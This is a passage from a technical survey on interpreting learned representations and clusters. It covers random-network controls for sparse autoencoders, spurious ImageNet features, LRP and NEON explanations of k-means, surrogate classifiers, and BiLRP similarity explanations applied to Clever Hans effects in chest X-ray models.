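Random directions, which nobody trained, were as readable as the neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rates for neurons and for random directions could each be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The gap between these rates and the rate for random sentences is much too large to be due to chance.

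Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of the representation, so the top sentences for a direction come from a different place in each. Sentences with nearby representations also tend to resemble each other, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction form an interpretable group. Finally, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns, with one recording 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

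Most of the directions' apparent meanings held in only one collection of sentences, but a few were general. The team sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which would almost never occur by chance.

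A cluster's name needs the same test. Someone can assign inputs from another source to their nearest cluster centres and check whether the name still fits. The name "pneumonia" would not fit the text model's cluster at any hospital that prints the mark on every X-ray.

### Readable features from random networks

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns many thousands of features and rebuilds each representation from a few of them. Researchers use it because these features are often easier to name than the original numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that are easy to name show that a model has learned something.

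In one study, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. Another language model then described 100 learned features from each autoencoder and was tested on whether it could use the descriptions to recognise where the features were active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Scores were near chance in a control where a word got new random numbers each time it appeared.

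Features from random networks may score well because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for that word, and "the word *Paris*" is an easy description to get right. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found something in trained models, not that they find nothing there.

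Clusters that follow a text mark are a problem for someone checking a representation, whether or not training produced them. Anyone who presents readable clusters as evidence that a model has learned the wanted feature should also run the random control, by inspecting an untrained copy of the model in the same way.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. When the autoencoder's directions were forced to stay close to random starting points, descriptions were about as accurate as for a normal autoencoder (0.87 compared with 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5).

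This is less striking than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could still be learned. When the part that decides where each feature is active stayed entirely random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A more worrying result comes from a test with 3,200 known features, in which three of four common types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while reproducing 71% of the variation in the data. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders.

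### Replies from late 2026

The BERT result was one of several reasons researchers turned from neurons to autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by the AI company Anthropic, reply that inspection should cover both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of them never mentions "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

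In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also conclude that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata attributes part of the earlier confusion to weak tools, so failing to find a pattern isn't conclusive either.

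These are good reasons to take neurons seriously again, but they don't refute the BERT result. The new work concerns units inside a network's layers, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the numbers in the final representation, which clustering and similarity search use. Shone and Dunlap's example even supports the warning about top examples, since reading the inputs alone would not have shown what the neuron does.

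### Reviewing ImageNet in 13 hours

Inspection has also worked on a large scale. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 1,000 ImageNet classes for unwanted features that can trigger a prediction on their own.

An image classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, Σ wⱼzⱼ, plus a constant. The team kept the separate products ψⱼ = wⱼzⱼ and ran PCA on them for the training images of one class. A component with direction v then contributes

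α = (Σ vⱼ) · Σ vⱼ(ψⱼ − ψ̄ⱼ)

to the class score, where ψ̄ⱼ is the class average. These contributions add up to the full score, apart from a constant, so each component has a known effect on the prediction. That is an advantage over an ordinary cluster.

For each class, a machine-learning researcher looked at ten components. Each component came with the five training images to which it contributed most, heat maps, and an artificial image made by altering a plain grey one until the component was strong. The researcher marked a component only if the artificial image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images contained that thing, and the heat maps highlighted it.

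Inspecting a class took about 45 seconds, and inspecting all 10,000 components took about 13 hours. The researcher found 337 unwanted features. A second person checked these and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second person saw only what the researcher had found, so this check removed mistakes but could not recover features the researcher had missed.

One component of the hummingbird class corresponded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training images. To confirm such findings, Neuhaus and colleagues searched other collections for photographs that contained the suspected feature but not the class object. Four classifiers labelled pictures of feeders as hummingbirds, even when bees were sitting on the feeders. They also labelled graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas.

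The team selected the photographs partly because classifiers got them wrong, so the photographs prove that the failures exist but not how common they are. An earlier search with looser criteria reported 630 unwanted features in 357 classes but missed the bird feeder. The real number is therefore uncertain, though 13 hours is a short time to get several hundred confirmed leads.

### A name can fit the images and still be wrong

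A cluster's name needs to be confirmed because even one that fits nearly every image may lead to a false conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using algorithms that cluster a model's errors. These algorithms are meant to let a person look at each cluster and work out what kind of image the model performs poorly on.

Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described where an object-detection model did badly. The groups came from two such algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, or were random samples of errors. The team then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that kind of object.

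Of the 180 descriptions, 136 could be tested, and 51% of these were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino was clearly better than random. How many images fitted a description had almost no relation to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall.

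This happens because these algorithms select errors. A group might consist of snowy photographs in which the model missed a stop sign, even though the model handles most snowy photographs well. The students could see how many images in the group were snowy, but not what share of all snowy images the group contained.

With an ordinary cluster, you can count both how many members have a property and how many examples with that property are members. In the text model's cluster, 90 of 100 members have an opacity, and 90 of the 100 X-rays with an opacity are members. For the text mark, both counts are 100 out of 100, so it explains the cluster better.

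The study also supports using more than one reader. Three students described each group, but all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the algorithms. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. The students were not specialists, and everyday photographs contain many things to comment on, so two radiologists might agree more often. Disagreement is also useful, because each description can be tested.

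### Features that people can't see

People can't see some unwanted features, however many images they open. One example is *high-frequency noise*, meaning tiny changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. Suppose one scanner adds a checkerboard pattern to its lung images, making alternate pixels one step brighter or darker on a scale of 256. A person wouldn't notice the pattern, but a network can detect it by subtracting neighbouring pixels and adding up the differences over the whole image. The differences from the lungs mostly cancel out, because neighbouring pixels there have similar brightness, while those from the checkerboard add up over tens of thousands of pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues found an anomaly detector that relied on high-frequency noise.

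Neuhaus and colleagues made their artificial images with a model trained to resist tiny changes to an image that are designed to mislead it, because an ordinary model would have produced noise that people can't interpret.

People inspecting images can easily miss faint compression traces, small shifts in overall brightness, and anything that the viewing software changes. Many medical images have more shades of grey than a screen displays, and a network often receives a shrunken or cropped version of the file. People should therefore view the image as the network receives it, with all processing applied.

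Averaging the images in a cluster can reveal differences too faint to see in any one of them. If a pixel's brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 steps, a shift of one step is lost in that variation. Over 1,600 images, the uncertainty of the average falls to 20/√1,600, or half a step, and the shift begins to show. Subtracting one cluster's average image from another's can therefore reveal a faint mark that is always in the same place, but not noise that differs from image to image. To detect such noise, people can compare how strongly brightness varies between neighbouring pixels in each cluster.

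## Explaining why an input was put in a cluster

A person looking at an image also sees parts that had no influence on its cluster. *Attribution* methods help narrow down which parts mattered by dividing a model's output into contributions from parts of the input, such as pixels or words. To explain a cluster assignment, they divide the evidence that the input belongs in that cluster rather than another.

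### Dividing a score among its inputs

Attribution is easiest for a model that is nearly linear. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, approximate the score of such a model as

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Here x̃ is a *reference point*, an input near x with a score of 0, and gᵢ is the rate at which the score changes with feature i. Each term is one feature's contribution, which is large only if the feature differs from its reference value and the score is sensitive to it.

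In a deep network, these rates can change so erratically between similar inputs that the contributions are very noisy. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Tinauer and colleagues used on their brain scans, reduces the noise by working back through the network one layer at a time:

1. Run the network forwards and keep every neuron's output a.
2. Give the output neuron a relevance R equal to its score.
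3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed.
4. Repeat until the relevance reaches the input.

In the simplest version, neuron j receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

where wⱼₖ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k in the layer above, and i runs over all the neurons that feed k.

Suppose a network's score is 10, and neurons P and Q contributed 6 and 4 to it. Pixels A and B fed P in the ratio 2:1, so they get 4 and 2 of P's 6. Pixels B and C fed Q in the ratio 1:3, so they get 1 and 3 of Q's 4. In total, A gets 4, B gets 3 and C gets 3, which again adds up to 10. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which introduced LRP in 2015, includes keeping this total constant in the method's definition. With the usual rules, the total is exact only if the neurons add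 no constants of their own, because a constant also gets a share of the score.

LRP is also fast. On one standard image network, Samek and colleagues' implementation explained 204 images per second, compared with 2.4 for a method that covers the image patch by patch and records how the score changes.

### K-means as a network

LRP needs a neural network, but k-means assigns inputs by comparing their distances to cluster centres. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) shows how to rewrite k-means as a network that makes the same assignments, without retraining. The paper calls the rewriting and the LRP step together NEON, short for "neuralization-propagation". Kauffmann was also first author on the 2024 Clever Hans study.

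K-means puts an input x in cluster c if x is closer to the centre μ_c than to any rival centre μ_k. The evidence against one rival is the difference between the squared distances:

h_k = |x − μ_k|² − |x − μ_c|²

When the squares are multiplied out, |x|² appears in both and cancels. What remains is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is what a network layer computes:

h_k = w_k·x + b_k, with w_k = 2(μ_c − μ_k) and b_k = |μ_k|² − |μ_c|²

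A further layer combines the rivals. The input belongs to c only if it beats all of them, so the smallest h_k decides. The 2019 version uses a soft minimum, which also takes some account of the other rivals:

f_c = −log Σₖ exp(−βh_k)

The setting β controls how strongly the nearest rival dominates. If cluster membership is treated as a probability, f_c is the logarithm of the odds that x belongs to c. A revision from December 2021, which later appeared in a journal, takes the ordinary minimum, f_c = min h_k, and applies the softness only when it divides the evidence among the rivals:

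R_k = f_c · exp(−βh_k) / Σₗ exp(−βhₗ)

The last step divides each rival's share among the features. Feature i gets a part proportional to w_ik(x_i − m_ik), where m_k is the midpoint between the two centres.

### An X-ray with a strong mark

Take an X-ray with two features, opacity and text mark, each scored from 0 to 10. Its own cluster has its centre at (3, 8), the only rival has its centre at (1, 0), and the X-ray itself is at (3, 8). Then

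w = 2(3 − 1, 8 − 0) = (4, 16)

b = (1² + 0²) − (3² + 8²) = −72

h = 4·3 + 16·8 − 72 = 68

The midpoint is (2, 4). Opacity contributes 4·(3 − 2) = 4 to the evidence and the mark contributes 16·(8 − 4) = 64, so the mark accounts for 94% of the total of 68.

A quicker way to get these numbers is to take each feature's squared difference from the rival centre and subtract its squared difference from the X-ray's own centre. This gives 2² − 0² = 4 for opacity and 8² − 0² = 64 for the mark. In the revised paper, Kauffmann and colleagues use this calculation as a competing method and report that it did as well as theirs with two clusters, where the formulas are identical.

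An X-ray at the rival centre, (1, 0), also has evidence of 68 for its own cluster, again with 4 from opacity and 64 from the mark feature. This X-ray has no mark, and that absence keeps it in its cluster.

### Compared with what?

The split of 4 and 64 depends on measuring from the midpoint. With another reference point x̃, feature i contributes w_i(x_i − x̃_i), which can give very different answers for the same X-ray and the same clusters:

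| Reference point (opacity, mark) | Opacity | Mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(2, 4)**, midway between the centres | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| **(0, 4.5)**, elsewhere on the boundary between the clusters | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| **(6, 3)**, elsewhere on the boundary | −12 | 80 | 68 |
| **(0, 0)**, neither feature present | 12 | 128 | 140 |
| **(1, 8)**, the same mark but a fainter opacity | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The features' contributions add up to the evidence at the X-ray minus the evidence at the reference point. This total is 68 for any reference point on the boundary, where the evidence is 0. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the total is 140, and adding the constant b, which is −72, gives the X-ray's evidence of 68.

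Each of the five rows is a correct answer to a different question. The top row explains why the X-ray is in this cluster and not the other. The bottom row explains how it differs from the X-ray of a patient at the same hospital whose lungs look clearer. The mark has no role in that comparison because both X-rays have it.

Kauffmann and colleagues prove that, with two clusters, their split equals the *Shapley value* measured from the midpoint. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from their reference values to their actual ones. The proof supports the formula given a reference point, but it doesn't show that the midpoint is the right one. Kauffmann and colleagues call the midpoint a natural choice, which seems fair when the question is why an input was put in one cluster and not the other.

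A heat map, which colours each pixel by its contribution, therefore needs a note of its reference point, because maps with different reference points are not comparable. The representation may still use a part of the image that the map leaves uncoloured. If every X-ray in the collection had the same mark, the two centres would have the same value for it, so its weight would be 0 and the map would leave it blank. With zero as the reference, a feature with a value of zero always has a contribution of zero, so the explanation of the X-ray at (1, 0) would not show the effect of the missing mark.

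A feature's contribution also differs from its causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for computing contributions, explains that most of these methods compute associations relative to a reference. Interpreting the results as effects of changing a feature requires assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

### A third cluster changes the answer

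The explanation also depends on which rival clusters exist. If we add a cluster centred at (9, 8), for patients with a much stronger opacity, its evidence value is 6² + 0² = 36. It becomes the nearest rival, so f_c falls from 68 to 36.

Kauffmann and colleagues recommend setting β to 1 divided by the average evidence in the dataset. If that average is 36, the new rival gets 71% of the evidence and the old one 29%. Only opacity separates the X-ray from the new rival, since their marks are equal. In total, opacity now contributes 26.1 and the mark 9.9.

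The mark's share has dropped from 94% to 27%, although the X-ray and its own cluster centre are the same as before. Someone looking for an unwanted feature should therefore look at the contributions for each rival separately, not only at their sum. The 2019 paper does this for handwritten digits. It found that one image of a "3" was put in its cluster mainly because the top part of the digit differed from a "5".

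### From centres to pixels

The method extends to two more flexible kinds of clustering. *Kernel k-means* can find curved or scattered groups by comparing an input with several representative points per cluster instead of a single centre. The network has four layers. The first has weights 2(uᵢ − uⱼ), where uᵢ is a point in the input's own cluster and uⱼ is one in a rival cluster, and the other three take soft maximums and minimums over these comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of points, so Kauffmann and colleagues suggest using about ten points per cluster.

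For standard kernel k-means, the network's boundaries exactly match the original ones only if the clusters are equally spread out in a certain sense. Otherwise the match is approximate, and the inputs that change cluster are worth counting.

*Deep k-means* clusters the representations from an encoder, so it is the version needed for checking a representation. The two k-means layers go on top of the encoder's layers. LRP first divides the evidence among the numbers in the representation, which mean little to a person, and then continues down through the encoder to the pixels. The encoder's layers need their own division rules, whose settings also affect the heat map.

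Kauffmann and colleagues used this to compare layers of VGG-16, an image network. They grouped the locations in a picture into eight clusters based on the network's outputs at each location. For a painting of dogs playing poker, clusters in a middle layer corresponded to the green background, the texture of fur and edges at various angles. Clusters after the last block of layers corresponded to the lamp, a painting on the wall and the dogs. The heat map for the dogs covered only their most distinctive parts and no longer their fur.

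Such maps suggest what information a layer keeps, but they come from a few pictures. For an artificial image of a spiral, the 2019 paper omits the last layer because that layer's clusters seemed meaningless.

### Newsgroup messages with 45% purity

The experiment most relevant to the problem of misleading scores used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 public mailing lists around 1996. Kauffmann and colleagues removed headers, footers, quotations and very common words. They turned each remaining word into a list of numbers, averaged these lists over each message and reduced the result to 50 dimensions with PCA. Then they clustered the messages with kernel k-means. Because averaging is linear, they could trace the evidence back to single words.

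Purity, the share of messages that come from the most common mailing list in their cluster, was 45%. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that common practice would reject the clusters because of this low purity. They then looked at pairs of messages that shared a cluster but came from different lists. In one pair, "evidence" and related words such as "court", "warrant" and "illegal" contributed strongly to both assignments. In another, one message discussed motorcycles and the other advertised a car rack for bikes. The words that mattered most were "bike", "car" and brand names. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the messages had meaningful similarities that the labels didn't capture.

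This shows that some of the disagreements behind the 45% are reasonable groupings, but not how many. The paper shows two pairs and doesn't report how the team picked them or how often the highlighted words made sense. The clustering also started from the true labels, which is an easier test than starting without them.

The revised paper repeats the experiment with different settings and new examples, and reports an adjusted Rand index of 32%. When the team fixed the assignments to the true labels and trained only the rest of the model, the index was still only 45% (a different measure from the 45% purity). This comparison is more informative than the highlighted words because it shows that this type of model could not reproduce the mailing lists well even when given the true labels, so 32% is less bad than it looks.

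One of the new examples also shows the risk of judging an assignment by its highlighted words. A message about the orbit of Mercury shares a cluster with a message from a list on atheism, and the highlighted words include "Einstein" and "atoms". But the atheism message mentions atoms only to argue that morals, unlike atoms, can't be observed. The words make the assignment look reasonable, but a person sorting by topic would probably separate the two messages.

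A count would need perhaps 100 messages drawn at random from those that don't match their cluster's main list. Readers would judge the highlighted words without knowing which messages had random words highlighted instead. If they accepted 60 of 100 real explanations, the true share would be between about 50% and 69%. The random highlights are necessary because people find patterns even in unrelated text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did.

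### The digit benchmark

Kauffmann and colleagues also compared their method with others on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They fixed the clusters to the ten digits, so the experiment tests the explanations and not the clustering. The explanations often made visual sense. For a "3", the relevant pixels included two empty areas on the left that would make the digit an "8" if filled in.

The test, called pixel-flipping, replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks as most relevant and measures how quickly the evidence for the cluster falls. A faster fall means a better explanation. The rival methods were:

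- **Sensitivity analysis**, which squares the rate at which the evidence changes with each pixel.
- **Gradient × input**, which multiplies that rate by the pixel's value.
- **A linear surrogate**, which fits a simple model between the image and a reference image on the cluster boundary.
- **Integrated gradients**, which adds up the rates along the path between those two images.

NEON did better than sensitivity analysis and gradient × input but worse than the linear surrogate and integrated gradients. Kauffmann and colleagues caution that the test favours the two best-scoring methods, because it replaces pixels with those of the reference image that both use. This objection is fair and fits with how much the reference point matters in the X-ray example. But the 2019 paper doesn't repeat the test with a neutral replacement, so it's unclear whether NEON would then have scored best. NEON's clearer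 advantage is speed, since finding the reference image takes much longer than running LRP.

The revision replaces this benchmark with a broader one. It starts from an empty input and adds features from most to least relevant, filling in the missing ones with plausible values or, for image networks, zeros. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how much of the time the partly rebuilt input falls in the right cluster. NEON had the best score on 14 of 16 clusterings. These are five of them:

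| Clustering | Random order | Squared feature values | Integrated gradients | NEON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Census data, 7 clusters** | 90.7 | 95.1 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| **Wine data, 6 clusters** | 78.4 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| **Newsgroups, 20 clusters** | 40.1 | 42.8 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| **Photographs, 100 clusters** | 32.4 | 53.3 | 41.9 | 65.1 |
| **Photographs, 1,000 clusters** | 23.0 | 32.5 | 6.8 | 23.4 |

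The column for squared feature values shows a method that ignores the clusters and ranks features by size. It came close to NEON on several small datasets, so winning there is weak evidence for NEON. NEON's margins on newsgroups and on 100 clusters of photographs are more convincing. In the bottom row, which has 1,000 clusters trained in a different way, NEON was barely better than random order, though a different LRP setting would have made it the best method again.

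For the photographs, the features were 256 channels in the middle of the network, not pixels. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how accurate pixel heat maps are, which someone looking for a printed mark would use.

### Stock market clusters

Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States*, clustered trading days from 1992 to 2012 into eight market states. Each day had 45 features, the correlations between the share prices of ten sectors such as energy and IT. The team used NEON to explain every day's assignment, then counted which feature was most often the most relevant in each cluster, a kind of count that the newsgroup experiment lacks.

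To test these eight features, Wand and colleagues trained 100 small networks to predict a day's cluster from them alone. The networks were correct about 90% of the time. Networks that used eight features chosen at random from the rest did noticeably worse.

So the features in the explanations carry most of the information about the clusters. This is good evidence for using the method on tables with readable features, but weaker evidence about which features k-means relied on. The correlations depend on one another, so one can predict a cluster just because it is related to another that k-means used. Wand and colleagues also point out that a relevant correlation need not be unusually high or low. It only has to distinguish one cluster from the others, which is why comparing the cluster averages by eye did not reveal it.

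### Decision trees and surrogate classifiers

A simpler option is to describe the clusters with a small decision tree, in which each step compares one feature with a threshold, such as "mark above 4". *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which every final branch contains exactly one cluster centre. The tree then defines a slightly different clustering, and the *price of explainability* measures the loss:

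price = cost of the best tree clustering / cost of the best clustering

The cost here is the total squared distance that k-means is designed to minimise, and a price of 1 means that using the tree does not increase it. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) cites experiments from 2020 in which the price was close to 1 on several real datasets. The theoretical guarantees are much weaker. *SpEx* (2025) reports that one well-known algorithm keeps the price for k-means within a bound that grows with the square of the number of clusters. Slanted cuts, which combine several features in one step, can reproduce the k-means clusters exactly but are harder to read.

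In the two-cluster X-ray example, the boundary is opacity + 4·mark = 18. The rule "mark above 4" approximates it but gives the wrong cluster for an X-ray with opacity 10 and mark 3, which k-means puts in the cluster with the strong marks. A tree like this is easy to explain to a doctor, but only if its features are readable. Most people can't interpret a threshold on one pixel or on one number in a representation.

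Many researchers instead train an ordinary classifier to predict the clusters and then explain the classifier. *EXALT* (2025), a software library for analysing optimisation problems, does this with SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. *An Explainable Unsupervised-to-Supervised Machine Learning Framework for Dietary Pattern Discovery* (2026) trains three types of classifier on British dietary data and applies SHAP to the best one. The paper acknowledges that this can look circular, because the clusters came from the same dietary features the classifier uses. It therefore treats high accuracy as a sign that the clusters are reproducible, not that they have any medical meaning.

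Such a *surrogate* can match the clusters perfectly and still give the wrong reason. Suppose that in the earlier text model, z = (o, 3t), with o for opacity and t for the mark, every X-ray has either both features or neither. The centres are then (1, 3) and (0, 0). In the direct calculation, opacity contributes 1² = 1 and the mark contributes 3² = 9, so 90% of the evidence comes from the mark. A tree that predicts the clusters from o and t can split on either feature and be right every time. If it splits on opacity, the explanation will be that the clusters are based on opacity in the lungs.

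Kauffmann and colleagues warn that a general-purpose surrogate may add a Clever Hans effect or hide one. For clusterings that they can't rewrite directly, such as hierarchical ones, they suggest adjusting a kernel k-means model until it matches the clustering. This model is still a surrogate, but its strategy stays closer to the original.

There is some evidence that a surrogate's explanations can fail to describe the system it imitates. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) trained several surrogates to imitate a simulation of residential segregation and compared their SHAP explanations. The surrogates fell into two groups with different explanations, and the paper concludes that in most cases these described the surrogate and not the simulation. The paper did not study clusters, and it still considers surrogates useful overall. Training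 surrogates of several types is an easy precaution because disagreement between them is a warning, though they could also agree because they all rely on the same wrong feature.

Importance scores can also fail to show how features combine. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the surrogate's accuracy drops. The paper notes that this identifies influential features but not patterns that involve several of them. If a cluster contained the X-rays with an opacity or a mark but not both, each feature would get a high score, but the scores wouldn't reveal the rule.

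### The smallest change that moves an input

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change that would move an input to another cluster, instead of dividing up the evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) shows how to calculate this change for k-means. For the X-ray at (3, 8), the nearest point on the boundary is (2, 4), so the opacity has to fall by 1 and the mark by 4. If only the mark can change, it has to fall to 3.75. If only the opacity can change, it would have to fall to −14, which is impossible because the scale starts at 0. So no change to the lungs alone could move this X-ray to the other cluster, which is easier to understand than "94% from the mark".

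With other kinds of clustering, counterfactuals may need a surrogate too. *GALACTIC* (2026), a method for time series, trains a classifier on the cluster assignments and searches for changes to an input that alter the classifier's prediction. The method requires the classifier to be accurate only for inputs like those in the dataset. An X-ray with half a text mark could easily be unlike them, so it's safer to run the altered image through the original encoder and clustering.

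## Explaining why two inputs count as similar, or one as unusual

A representation on its own has no single number for an explanation to divide up, whereas a cluster assignment has the evidence for one cluster over its rivals. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that a representation's individual values usually mean nothing to the user, so there is no obvious one to explain.

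People usually use a representation by comparing it with others. A search for similar scans compares the representations of two scans, and an automatic quality check in a factory compares a new product's representation with those of earlier products. Each comparison produces a single score, which an attribution method can divide among the parts of the input.

### Similarity comes from pairs of features

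A simple similarity score is the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers of two representations and adds up the results:

y = z₁z′₁ + z₂z′₂ + …

The squared distance between two representations z and z′ is |z|² + |z′|² − 2y, where y is their dot product. If all representations have the same length, a larger dot product therefore means a smaller distance.

In the earlier text model, z = (1·o, 3·t), two X-rays that both show an opacity and a text mark each have the representation (1, 3), so their similarity is 1·1 + 3·3 = 10. The marks contribute 9 and the opacities 1. Removing the mark from either X-ray would remove the whole 9, so that contribution comes from the two marks together rather than from either X-ray alone.

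The same split works for any model that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results:

y = Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xᵢ x′ⱼ

Here wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to each number in the representation. In the text model, these lists are (1, 0) for opacity and (0, 3) for the mark. Their dot product is 0, so an opacity in one X-ray never matches a mark in the other.

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, explain that methods that score one feature at a time are not enough for similarities. Two more invented models show why:

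| | Model A: z = o + t | Model B: z = (√2·o, √2·t) |
|---|---|---|
| **Similarity of two X-rays with both features** | 4 | 4 |
| **Heat map of either X-ray** | Opacity 2, mark 2 | Opacity 2, mark 2 |
| **Opacity with opacity, mark with mark** | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| **Opacity with mark, mark with opacity** | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The two models' heat maps are identical, but only model A matches an opacity in one X-ray with a text mark in the other, as if it treated all white patches alike. If one X-ray has only an opacity and the other has only a text mark, model A therefore gives the pair a similarity of 1, while model B gives it 0.

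A dot product reflects only features that both inputs have. Two X-rays with neither feature are both represented as (0, 0), so their dot product is 0 even though the distance between them is also 0. This differs from the explanations of k-means clusters, in which a missing mark could count as evidence.

### BiLRP multiplies heat maps

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this idea to deep networks with a method called BiLRP:

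1. Run both inputs through the network.
2. For each number in the first representation, use LRP to divide it among the features of the first input. Do the same for the second.
3. For each number, multiply every contribution in the first map by every contribution in the second.
4. Add up the products over all the numbers in the representation.

As a formula, the contribution of feature i in the first input and feature j in the second is

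Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ LRP(zₖ, x)ᵢ · LRP(z′ₖ, x′)ⱼ

This works because LRP divides each of zₖ and z′ₖ into parts that add up to it. Multiplying out the two sums splits zₖz′ₖ, one term of the dot product, into a product for each pair of features.

In the text model, the first number's maps are (1, 0) for both X-rays, so the pair of opacities contributes 1. The second number's maps are (0, 3) for both, so the pair of marks contributes 9. The total is again 10.

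Eberle and colleagues derived the method by passing relevance down from pairs of neurons to pairs in the layer below. Large networks have too many pairs to do this directly, but they proved that combining separate LRP maps gives the same result. This takes one LRP run per input for each number in the representation. As with LRP, the contributions add up exactly only if the network's neurons add no constants.

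The output can still be very large, since two images of 224 × 224 pixels form about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. Researchers therefore combine pixels into patches and draw lines between the pairs of patches that contribute most. To save time, Eberle and colleagues also reduced each representation to 100 numbers with a random projection.

One test of BiLRP used a small network trained to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so the right explanation was known. BiLRP's maps agreed with the true matches better than maps from three simpler methods did. However, the network had only two hidden layers, and BiLRP's lead depended on a setting that favours positive weights, so the result is modest evidence that BiLRP is accurate on large image models.

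### A corner flag and a small white calf

Applied to VGG-16, the image network from the clustering experiments, BiLRP often highlighted sensible matches, such as the eyes of two birds. But it also showed the network matching a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In another pair of pictures, each with a large animal, most of the similarity came from a small white calf at the side.

Such maps can also suggest hypotheses to test in separate experiments. For pairs of faces, Eberle and colleagues found that similarity in the last layer came from little more than the eyes or nose, while in a middle layer it came from more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had discarded too much detail. They confirmed this by training classifiers to recognise 605 people, which were 62% accurate using the middle layer and 19% accurate using the last.

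Another experiment measured how similarly a network represented nearby video frames, compared with frames in general. A high ratio would normally count in the network's favour, because it suggests that the network recognises the same scene despite movement. The ratio rose from 2.3 in an early layer to 4.0 in the last. But in a clip of a footballer taking a corner, a good part of the similarity came from the corner flag, which didn't move. In a clip of a golfer, some of it came from a small red object in the grass.

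Eberle and colleagues also compared VGG-16 with a purpose-built network on astronomical tables from early printed books. The purpose-built network matched digits with digits, while part of VGG-16's similarity came from the borders of the tables. They present this as a clear verdict, but it comes from a single pair of tables, which can reveal a fault but can't show how common it is.

### Printed text on COVID-19 X-rays

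Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) used BiLRP to look for unwanted features in widely used image models (*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*). The journal version's abstract summarises the results without numbers, and the 2024 preprint gives the results in detail.

CLIP is a model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is a version further trained on radiology images. To imitate the early months of the pandemic, the team combined two collections of chest X-rays. One had 2,597 older X-rays from a single hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none with COVID-19. The other, a public collection on GitHub, had 535 X-rays from many sources, 342 of them with COVID-19. The team then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19.

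| Test X-rays | Balanced accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| **All (70 with COVID-19, 70 without)** | 88.6% | 14% |
| **GitHub (70 with, 25 without)** | 75.2% | 40% |
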